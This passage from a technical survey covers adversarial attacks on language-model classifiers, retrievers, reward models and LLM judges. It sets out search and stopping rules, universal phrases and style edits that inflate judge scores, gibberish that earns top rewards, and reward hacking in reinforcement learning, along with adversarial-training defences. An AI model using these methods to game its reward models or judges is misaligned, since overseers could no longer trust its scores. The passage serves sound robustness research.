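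Noise seems to have had little effect on their overall result. About 46.1% of individual calls on attacked requests were wrong, almost the same as the 46.3% of attacks with at least two wrong calls out of three. Leaving out character edits, 36.2% of attacks had a hit during the search within 24 queries, and 35.7% succeeded in the later calls. Within 96 queries, the rates were 45.6% and 48.3%. A first-hit rule would therefore have reported similar rates, but it would have returned weaker edits.

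Xu and colleagues stop the search after a round in which the preselected wrong option reaches a probability of at least 0.7. They finish the round even if its first sentence reaches that level, because a later sentence may raise the probability further. Across all four systems, the average search used 41.9 of its 64 possible evaluations, because some searches stopped early and some sentences were rejected.

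The search stops when the target reaches 0.7, but any selection of the target counts as a success. By that definition, the success rate on Jev is 61.4% (312 of 508 decisions). The target reached 0.7 in 229 of the successful cases. In the other 83, the search ran to its last round without reaching that threshold. Requiring 0.7 for success would lower the rate to 45.1% on the same calls.

During the search, Xu and colleagues call Jev only once for each added text, so a single lucky answer can count as a success. They later retested 100 of the 312 successful cases. For each case, they sent the successful text with the highest original target probability ten more times, bypassing the cache that would have returned the stored answer. The target won at least eight of the ten calls in 97 cases, and all ten in 93.

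They also repeated the unedited questions. In 94 of the 100 cases, the unedited question produced the correct answer at least eight times out of ten, and an edited version produced the target at least eight times. If the same share applied to all the successes, the success rate on Jev would fall from 61.4% to about 58%, so chance explains only a small part of the reported successes.

The audit is weaker evidence for the attack's reported speed. It tested the strongest successful text for each question, which may have come later than the first successful text. If the first flip was a lucky reading at 16 calls and a reliable one followed at 40, the audit confirms the success, but the budget curve still records it at 16. The curve can rise too early even if its final height is nearly right.

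Liu and colleagues stop searching at the first confirmed flip. They then shorten the suffix, keeping each deletion if a single call still gives the wrong answer. If the shortened suffix fails a repeat of the two-of-three test, the search returns the longer one. Shortening can remove much of the margin. For example, a deletion that lowers the wrong answer's average from 0.60 to 0.52 passes the single-call check 69% of the time.

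Some of their suffixes end well past the boundary. On one long email, a seven-token suffix raised the probability of "no" to 0.77. Across the nine main datasets, they confirmed 58 flips during their searches, but only 50 of these appeared in at least six of ten fresh calls. Counting only those 50 lowers the success rate from 32% to 28%. The other eight may include weak real flips as well as false ones, since an edit that averages 0.52 fails this test about one time in six.

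The universal searches also stop at the boundary, when the average probability of "no" over ten training documents exceeds 0.5 and the result passes confirmation. Seven of the nine searches stopped this way, after trying between 2,003 and 4,782 of the 5,000 allowed candidates. On average, they left about a third of the candidates untried. Continuing the search to raise the probability of "no" further might have flipped more of the unseen documents, so the reported 43% may partly reflect the decision to stop. The other two searches tried all 5,000 candidates without crossing 0.5, and their suffixes flipped only 10% of unseen documents.

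### Maximum-confidence attacks and transfer

An edit that barely flips one model's answer may not flip another's. Suppose two models both give the correct answer to a yes/no question a probability of 0.95 (a log margin of about 3), and an edit has 70% as much effect on the second model's margin as on the first's. An edit just strong enough to flip the first model would then fail to flip the second.

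| Edit | Fall in log margin on first model | Wrong answer on first model | Fall on second model | Wrong answer on second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped just past the flip | 3.2 | 0.55 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| Searched for high loss | 5.0 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.62 |

Both edits flip the first model, but only the stronger one flips the second. To transfer at this 70% rate, an edit must lower the first model's log margin by at least 4.3, enough to give the wrong answer a probability of about 0.78.

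Researchers faced the same choice in earlier work on images and malware. Many attacks on image classifiers searched for the smallest change that crossed the decision boundary. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, distinguished these minimum-distance attacks from maximum-confidence attacks, which limit the amount of change and push the model as far towards the wrong answer as that limit allows. Minimum-distance attacks measure how close an input lies to the boundary, while maximum-confidence attacks better represent an attacker who is free to use the whole allowance and may not know the target model exactly.

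Carlini and Wagner's image attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. Raising this margin made the altered images more likely to fool a second network, but also required larger changes to the images.

Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed what else transfer depends on. If an attacker moves a numerical input a small distance ε in the direction of the surrogate model's gradient, the change in the target model's loss is approximately

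ε × (size of the target's gradient) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A larger ε helps if the gradients point in similar directions. If they are at right angles, moving further gains nothing, and if they point in opposite directions, it lowers the target's loss. A target with small gradients is also harder to attack. High loss on the surrogate is therefore useful only as far as the two models share the weakness behind it.

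Text edits don't follow this formula closely, because replacing a word or adding an argument is not a small step. The limit still applies, since a long search can raise the loss by exploiting a quirk of one model, as the character edits found on Jev probably did.

The suffixes used on Jev also show that a suffix's success on its original task doesn't reliably predict its success on other tasks. One suffix from Liu and colleagues flipped only 50% of unseen documents in its original dataset, a set of full scientific papers, but at least 90% of documents in five other datasets. The questions in those datasets may have been easier to attack.

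A confirmed flip may not carry over to another form of the same question. In 33 confirmation calls for the 11 successful email suffixes, Jev wrongly answered the yes/no question used in the search 31 times. The same calls also asked Jev to choose between two named options, and it chose wrongly only once. Searching on the choice question did find an effective suffix, so that format was also vulnerable. The original suffixes seem to have been specific to the yes/no format.

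Xu and colleagues prefer texts that reached 0.7 when they test transfer to other models, but neither they nor Hu and colleagues compare such texts with weaker ones for the same questions. The case for high-loss edits on typed decision models therefore rests on the earlier work and on the arithmetic of the margin. A direct test would save two edits from each search, the first confirmed flip and the one with the highest loss at the end, and try both on the same new models.

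### Confidence-bound stopping

A search that continues for the highest loss still needs a rule for stopping when more calls are unlikely to change its choice. In their study of false entries in agents' memories, Zou and colleagues stop when statistical bounds show that the chosen edit is close to the best available.

They write and filter a finite set of candidate edits before measuring any results, and add none afterwards. The set includes leaving the memory unedited. Each edit's score is its loss gap, averaged over pairs of runs with clean and edited memory. A single pair gives a difference between −1 and 1. After each pair, the search updates a lower bound L(a) and an upper bound U(a) on the score of edit a. It gives more runs to the edits with the highest bounds and drops an edit from further testing when

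U(a) < highest L − η,

where η is the gap from the best edit that the researcher will tolerate. The search can certify its chosen edit c when

highest U − L(c) ≤ η.

Suppose η is 0.05 and three edits have these bounds.

| Edit | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The search drops C, because 0.10 is below 0.20 − 0.05. It can't certify A yet, because A's bounds, 0.20 and 0.26, are 0.06 apart. If more runs narrow them to 0.21 and 0.25, the difference falls to 0.04 and the search stops. B might still be better than A, but by no more than 0.03.

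The bounds must hold simultaneously at every point in the search. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for one check after a fixed number of runs. If a researcher checks it after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good, the chance of an error rises well above 5%. Zou and colleagues use bounds that account for repeated checking and the number of candidates.

A certificate means that, with at least the chosen probability, no edit in the fixed set scores more than η above the selected one. A better edit may exist outside the set. The result applies only to the agent and the mix of tasks used in the search, and it assumes that each new pair of runs gives an unbiased measurement. It also doesn't show that the edit does much harm, because if every candidate were harmless, the search could correctly certify one with no effect.

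Some searches end without a certificate. Zou and colleagues allow up to 800 pairs of runs, and if the bounds are still too wide by then, they return the chosen edit and label the search unresolved. Even if all 800 pairs went to one edit, a standard 95% bound that assumes nothing about the variance would put its score within about ±0.10, which is as large as the average gain in the loss gap that they report for selecting by severity. Bounds that account for the variance can be much narrower when it is low.

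The searches on Jev can't use this rule directly because they keep producing new candidates. A researcher could instead take the last 64 suffixes from a search and test only those. With a standard deviation of 0.04, about 45 calls per suffix, or about 2,900 in total, would measure all 64 averages to within 0.02 at an overall confidence of 95%. This assumes that the noise level is known and that the researcher checks the results only once, at the end. Without any assumption about the noise, the same precision would take about 9,800 calls per suffix.

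## Reward models, rankers and language-model judges

Unlike the attacks on Jev, which change a decision about one text, attacks on reward models and search rankers change the order of two or more texts, so the loss has to compare the texts' scores.

### The pairwise loss

For a prompt with a better and a worse response, a reward model's loss on the correct order is

loss = −ln σ(s₊ − s₋), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

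where s₊ and s₋ are again the scores of the better and the worse response. The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns the gap between them into P(chosen), the probability in the usual training objective.

| Gap (better minus worse) | Probability that the better response wins | Loss | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | correct |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | correct |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | tie |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | wrong |

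The order reverses when the loss passes ln 2 (about 0.69), as in any choice between two outcomes. If an attack moves the score gap from 2 to −0.1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.74. About three-quarters of that rise happens by the time the gap reaches 0.2, but an attack that stops there doesn't count towards the success rate because the order hasn't reversed. Well past the reversal, the loss grows by almost 1 for each point, so a gap of −5 has a loss of 5.01.

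Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss, because the number cancels in the gap between two scores. Doubling every score preserves their order but changes the loss. For example, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.4, and its loss falls from 0.60 to 0.51. Losses from two reward models are therefore comparable only if their scores are on the same scale.

A ranker usually has to put one relevant passage above many irrelevant ones. Its loss has one term for each rival:

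loss = −ln [exp(s₊/T) / (exp(s₊/T) + the sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over the irrelevant passages)],

where T, the temperature, sets how much a difference in scores counts. Tamber and colleagues train their rankers with seven irrelevant passages for each relevant one. With eight passages in total, a loss between 0.69 and 2.08 (ln 8) doesn't determine which passage comes first.

### Lowering the better text or raising the worse one

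An attacker can shrink the gap between two responses' scores by lowering the better response's score or raising the worse one's. A change of 1.5 in either case has the same effect on the pairwise loss. The two attacks are equivalent if the model scores each text separately, there are only two texts, and the software uses only the gap or the order.

Lowering a good text's score and raising a bad text's score have different effects when there are more than two texts. Suppose a developer picks the best of three drafts, two good ones with scores of 5 and 4 and a bad one with a score of 1. Lowering the top draft's score to 3 makes the other good draft win, which does little harm, but raising the bad draft's score to 6 makes the bad draft win. The effects also differ when a developer uses the score as a reward in training. Raising a bad response's score teaches the chatbot to write more like it,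 while lowering a good response's score only discourages good writing. If a judge reads two texts together, editing one can also change the other's score.

Most studies edit the worse text to raise its score. This matches the usual threat, since a spammer or a weak student controls only their own text and wants it to score well. It also makes it easier to avoid changing which text is actually better. A bad response stays bad when a search for adversarial edits fills it with misspellings, but the same misspellings could make a good response worse than its rival.

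### Attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models, all of them small, with between 110 million and 3 billion parameters. A retriever converts the query and each passage separately into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, which is fast enough to search millions of passages. A reranker reads the query and one passage together and re-sorts the retriever's best results.

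The main attacks edit an existing text that should score badly. They use three kinds of edit:

- rudimentary edits, which insert, delete or swap characters and duplicate, delete or swap words
- HotFlip token swaps, which require the model's weights
- swaps proposed by a masked language model, which fit the context better

A beam search keeps 16 texts and makes 16 edited versions of each at every step. It scores all 256 and keeps the best 16 for the next step, up to eight of which may be carried over from the previous step. It can run for 512 steps, scoring about 131,000 candidates for one text.

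For the rankers, Tamber and colleagues edited three passages per query that human assessors had marked irrelevant. An attack succeeded if the edited passage ranked first, out of 8.8 million passages for the retriever or about 100 for the reranker. For the reward model, they used 100 prompts, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, and kept only prompts whose responses every tested model had ordered correctly. An attack succeeded if the edited rejected response outscored the chosen one.

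The table shows success rates before any adversarial training. The average number of steps is in brackets and counts each failed search as 512 steps.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary edits | 99.7% (62.7) | 94.2% (122) | 93.3% (97.9) |
| HotFlip swaps | 100% (16.2) | 97.9% (61.8) | 95.3% (93.8) |
| Masked-model swaps | 100% (33.9) | 93.8% (87.6) | 99.3% (48.6) |
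| Unrelated sentence added | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Query added to an irrelevant passage | 4.31% | 3.08% | – |

The three searches succeeded on nearly every text, so the number of steps distinguishes the models better than the success rate does. On the reward model, masked-model swaps took an average of 48.6 steps, or about 12,400 scored candidates, far more than the few dozen queries that successful arguments and commands needed on Jev.

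Having the weights helped in attacks on the rankers but not on the reward model, where swaps proposed by a masked language model took about half as many steps as the gradient-based HotFlip. An attacker who can see only the reward model's scores could therefore do at least as well as one who has its weights.

The last two rows involve no search. In the first of them, Tamber and colleagues inserted a sentence of random text from the web or Wikipedia into a relevant passage or a chosen response, and counted any rise in its score as a success. A higher score for the better response widens the gap to its original rival and lowers the pairwise loss, so this test measures a different failure, in which the text with the irrelevant sentence outscores the clean version. The 31.2% for the retriever therefore can't be compared with the 100% above it. The last row does measure a change in ranking, because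 the irrelevant passage had to reach first place.

The searches did not limit how much the edits could change a text's meaning, and most of the resulting texts are unreadable. The correct order usually stays the same, because an irrelevant passage full of random characters is still irrelevant. This is less certain for masked-model swaps. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine after 113 swaps. By then its second half mentioned coffee and its effects, though it still didn't answer the question. In another, a rejected response explained how to do something harmful, and the swaps turned its last steps into a garbled warning that such content is illegal. A careful reader might call that an improvement, although the first five steps were unchanged. Some of the score changes counted as successes for masked-model swaps may therefore be partly justified.

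Better reward models were not consistently more robust. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Rudimentary edits succeeded on 86.0% of responses with the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% with the 3-billion model and 84.0% with the 8-billion model. The largest model was the most likely to raise a response's score when an unrelated sentence was added.

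### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data so it learns to score them correctly. Tamber and colleagues compared several versions, starting from the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

One version never edits the text. It changes the token embeddings instead. It starts from a small random change, takes one step along the gradient to increase the cross-entropy as much as possible, and cuts the result back if it exceeds a limit ε. The model then trains on the sum of two losses:

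total loss = loss(original embeddings) + loss(changed embeddings).

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image research, is the only part of the study that directly maximises the loss on the correct output, whereas the study's attacks only raise the score of one text.

For rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and added sentences, the training makes one edit to each text and applies a squared hinge penalty:

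penalty = w × max(0, s(edited) − s(original))²,

where w sets the strength. If an edit raises a score from 1.0 to 1.3, the penalty is 0.09w. If it lowers the score, the penalty is zero. When the training adds a query to an irrelevant passage, the penalty instead applies if that passage outscores the relevant one. A further version penalises any difference in score between a text and its paraphrase.

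The combined version uses PGD on every example and one randomly chosen type of edit on each text. It leaves out paraphrases, which had helped little. The table shows attack success rates on the reward model at medium training strength.

| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Unrelated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
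| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Added sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of small edit gave some protection against the others. For example, training on HotFlip swaps cut the success rate of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 73.7%. No method gave much protection against masked-model swaps, although the combined training raised the average number of steps from 48.6 to 83.1.

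The rates remain high because the penalties discourage a rise in score after a single edit, but a search can add up hundreds of small rises. Suppose the chosen response leads by 3 points. If training halves the average gain per edit from 0.06 to 0.03, the search needs 100 steps instead of 50, which is still well within its budget. Consistent with this, successful rudimentary attacks on the reward model took about 68 steps on average before the combined training and about 136 after it.

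Protection transferred much less reliably between small edits and added text. On the reranker, training on rudimentary edits slightly increased the share of added sentences that raised a score, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on added text cut that share to 0.20% but made HotFlip swaps easier, reducing the average from 61.8 steps to 52.4. For reward models, however, training on added sentences protected against small edits better than PGD did.

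The likely reason is that an unrelated sentence is a much larger change than a different letter or a slightly shifted embedding, so a model can learn to ignore one kind of edit without learning to ignore the other. A developer who tests a model only against the kind of edit used in its training will overestimate its robustness.

Training for robustness did not reduce accuracy much. With the combined training, average ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. The reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

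### Effects on later reinforcement learning

A chatbot in training also acts as an attacker on its reward model through what researchers call reward hacking. It tries many responses and learns to repeat those that score well, even if the high scores come from a flaw in the reward model.

To test whether robust reward models reduce it, Tamber and colleagues trained some chatbots with ordinary reward models and others with adversarially trained ones. In the main comparison, the chatbot and the reward model each had 8 billion parameters. A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair of answers presented in both orders. The penalty in the table discourages the chatbot from moving away from its starting point.

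| Reward model's adversarial training | Penalty | Wins against the ordinary reward model | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences are statistically significant but small, at 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also tended to stay closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking but isn't a direct measure of it.

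The gain could reflect a more accurate reward model, since medium-strength training also raised accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8%. The high-strength results count against this explanation, because that reward model was only 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one and had slightly worse loss on held-out pairs, yet its chatbots did about as well as the medium-strength ones. The judge is itself a scoring model, so style could still have influenced the results.

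### Meaningless text with high rewards

A search that starts from an existing response can find only texts that its edits can produce. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write new responses that score well, without requiring them to mean anything.

A language model generates a series of numbers, and a vocabulary list gives the piece of text for each number. Zhang, Huo and colleagues looked up the numbers from a Qwen model in the vocabulary of a Llama reward model, which turned fluent answers into nonsense. In a second version of the method, they used a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary to scramble responses written by a Llama model.

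They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the scrambled text. For each prompt, the attacking model wrote eight responses, and the training compared each reward with the average of the eight:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Responses with a positive advantage became more likely. The attack needed only the scores, not the reward model's weights.

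The main target was the Llama-based, 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The test used 100 prompts with eight responses each, and a response succeeded if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Mean reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
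| Trained attacker, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained attacker, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

A GPT-5 answer that scores 17.48 and a meaningless response that scores 43.78 have a gap of −26.3, which gives a pairwise loss of 26.3. The reward model's implied probability that the GPT-5 answer is better is about 4 in a trillion.

The high scores came from the search. Random tokens scored badly, and the attacker's responses with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 before training. A second Skywork model, based on Qwen, had the same weakness, with a mean reward of 8.12 for GPT-5's answers and 16.86 and 14.81 for the two kinds of nonsense.

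Zhang, Huo and colleagues truncated the responses from the first version and scored them again. The average reward was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens but above 30 at the full 2,048, so a test on short responses would have missed the problem.

The attack shows that a reward model's top rank on a benchmark of normal responses is weak evidence of how it scores text far outside that benchmark. It doesn't show that ordinary training would lead a chatbot to write the kind of text used in the attack, because a chatbot in training normally starts from fluent language, and developers usually penalise it for moving far from it. The attackers removed that penalty and scrambled the text from the start.

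### Finding and repairing failures

Good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores are both useful for repairing a reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for both by steering a language model as it generates text.

To find a good response with a low score, they start from a model that has learned to write preferred responses. At each position, they take the most probable next tokens and choose the one that minimises

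r(text so far + token) − α ln π(token),

where r is the reward, π is the writing model's probability and α sets how much fluency counts. They print a plus sign before the second term, but with a positive α that would favour improbable tokens, so the minus sign is probably what they intended. To find a bad response with a high score, they train a second model on the same preferences reversed, and choose tokens that raise both the reward and the probability.

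This method generates new responses instead of editing old ones. The new responses have no human labels, so the method relies on the assumption that a model trained on preferred responses still writes good ones while the search steers it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check how often the new responses were good.

A comparison with simpler methods suggests that lowering a good response's score is harder than raising a bad one's. Random changes and prompts about specific attributes found bad responses with high scores about as well as the new guided search did, but they mostly failed to find good responses with low scores. The guided search was better at finding those.

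To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest pairwise loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They generate new good and bad responses to these prompts, keep those that reverse the model's ranking, and retrain the model on them with the correct order. On the Anthropic Helpful–Harmless dataset, this increases the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. That is almost exactly two new pairs for each selected pair, so either every attempt reversed the ranking or the count was taken before filtering.

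They then tested four changes to responses: extra length, capital letters, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words. On average, the repaired models lost less accuracy than the originals, although they did slightly worse with capital letters. On unedited pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on PKU BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these falls are about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance.

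The four changes were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the repaired models would resist a new search. Experience with adversarial training suggests such a search would still succeed but need more steps. Pathmanathan and Huang say that their method does not make a reward model universally robust.

### Attacks on language-model judges

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) was the first study of adversarial attacks on language models used as judges. The attacks used universal phrases, each meant to raise the score of any text it was appended to.

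Raina and colleagues used a greedy search to build the phrase one word at a time. For judges that grade one text at a time, the search maximised the average grade. For judges that compare two texts, it maximised the probability that the text with the phrase would win, summed over both orders of the two texts. Each search needed only 40 summaries or 24 dialogue responses and ran on a small open model, FlanT5-XL. The resulting phrases made Llama 2, Mistral and ChatGPT give the top grade regardless of the text's quality.

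JudgeDeceiver, another attack from 2024, used gradients to optimise a sequence of tokens inside one candidate response. Its main objective was to raise the probability that the judge would name this response the best, whatever the others contained. Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest because the judges they targeted are several generations old.

Recent work has moved towards edits that look like ordinary writing. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, developed BITE, which exploits the known preferences of judges for certain styles. It starts with a good answer and has a language model restyle it, for example by making it longer or changing its tone, while keeping the content the same. There are eight possible edits. For each edit b, BITE estimates how much it will raise the score of the current answer, and it picks the edit with the highest value of

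predicted gain(b) + α × uncertainty(b).

The second term makes it try edits whose effects are still uncertain. After each query, it updates the prediction for the edit it used and adds the new answer to a small pool of the best answers so far.

Over 25 rounds, BITE raised scores by an average of 1.35 to 2.01 across five judges, and Yang and colleagues report success rates above 65%. The gains varied more when the judges graded research papers on a 9-point scale.

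| Judge | Original score | Repeated general rewriting | Random choice of style edit | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

The summary figure of 1 to 2 points fits only the first two judges. Scores from the other three changed by half a point or less, and two of those judges' scores had little room to rise. Most of the gain came from drawing on a varied list of edits and keeping the best results. With DeepSeek-R1, choosing edits at random gained 1.64 points, compared with 1.96 for BITE's learned choice.

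The 65% success rate needs more caution because an attack counts as a success if the restyled answer outscores the original by any amount. If a judge gave an identical answer a higher score 5% of the time by chance, the best of 25 repeated calls would beat the original 72% of the time with no edit. Chance can't explain why varied edits beat repeated rewriting with the same number of tries, but the success rate would be more informative alongside the rate for unedited answers scored the same number of times.

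Judges also differ in what they reward. Nearly all of those tested favoured longer answers and italics, but Gemini and Qwen scored answers with more special characters higher, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored them lower. Edits optimised for one judge therefore often failed on another. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a broader assessment, tested ten judge models against 15 attacks and found no model family that was consistently robust.

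The attacks on reward models, rankers and judges differ in whether they edit an existing text and in whether anyone knew the correct result.

| Attack | Text | What the search optimises | Correct order or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues, edit searches | edits an existing one | the score of an irrelevant passage or rejected response | known from the benchmark |
| Zhang, Huo and colleagues | writes a new one | the reward | assumed, since nonsense is worse than a real answer |
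| Pathmanathan and Huang | writes a new one | a low reward for good text or a high one for bad text | inferred from the model that wrote it |
| Raina and colleagues | adds a phrase to an existing one | the average grade or chance of winning | human ratings exist, but the search ignores them |
| JudgeDeceiver | adds a sequence to an existing one | the probability of the attacker's verdict | plays no part in the search |
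| Yang and colleagues | restyles an existing one | the judge's score | unknown |

Whether a higher score is an error depends on the last column. If a universal phrase gives every summary the top grade, most of those grades must be wrong, because the summaries differ in quality. BITE's effect is harder to interpret, because a restyled answer may be clearer and may deserve some of the extra points. The case for an error is strongest on factual questions, where presentation should not affect correctness, and Yang and colleagues found that BITE worked on those too.

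### Why grades moved more easily than comparisons

Raina and colleagues searched for their phrases using FlanT5-XL, and even on that model the phrases raised comparison scores only marginally. Poor transfer to other judges therefore can't fully explain why the phrases changed grades more than comparison scores.

One possible reason is that a comparison gives the judge a reference point. When a judge grades a single text, only the instructions define what a 3 or a 5 means, and an added phrase can shift that standard. When the judge compares the edited text with a clean one, the added phrase is easier to detect.

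The order of the texts also makes comparisons harder to attack. Raina and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so a phrase that made the judge favour whichever text came first would help in one order and hurt in the other. A phrase meant to raise a single text's grade only has to work in one position.

Part of the difference may come from the units. Suppose a phrase adds 1 point to a judge's internal score for a text. On a 5-point scale, the grade might rise from 3 to 4, which looks like a large effect. If the text is instead compared with one that is 3 points better, the gap narrows from −3 to −2, and its probability of winning rises only from 0.05 to 0.12. Against a text only half a point better, the same phrase would change the winner. A fair comparison of the two formats needs a common measure, such as how many places the edited text gains in a ranking.

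Comparisons can be vulnerable too. JudgeDeceiver targeted them directly, and Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional tone changed many comparative verdicts. Yang and colleagues also raised scores in comparisons, where their varied style edits outperformed general rewriting by a particularly wide margin.

A reward model also scores each response separately, without the safeguard of comparing them directly. A meaningless response that scores 43.78 will rank above any response with a lower score, even if the difference would be obvious to a judge reading both.
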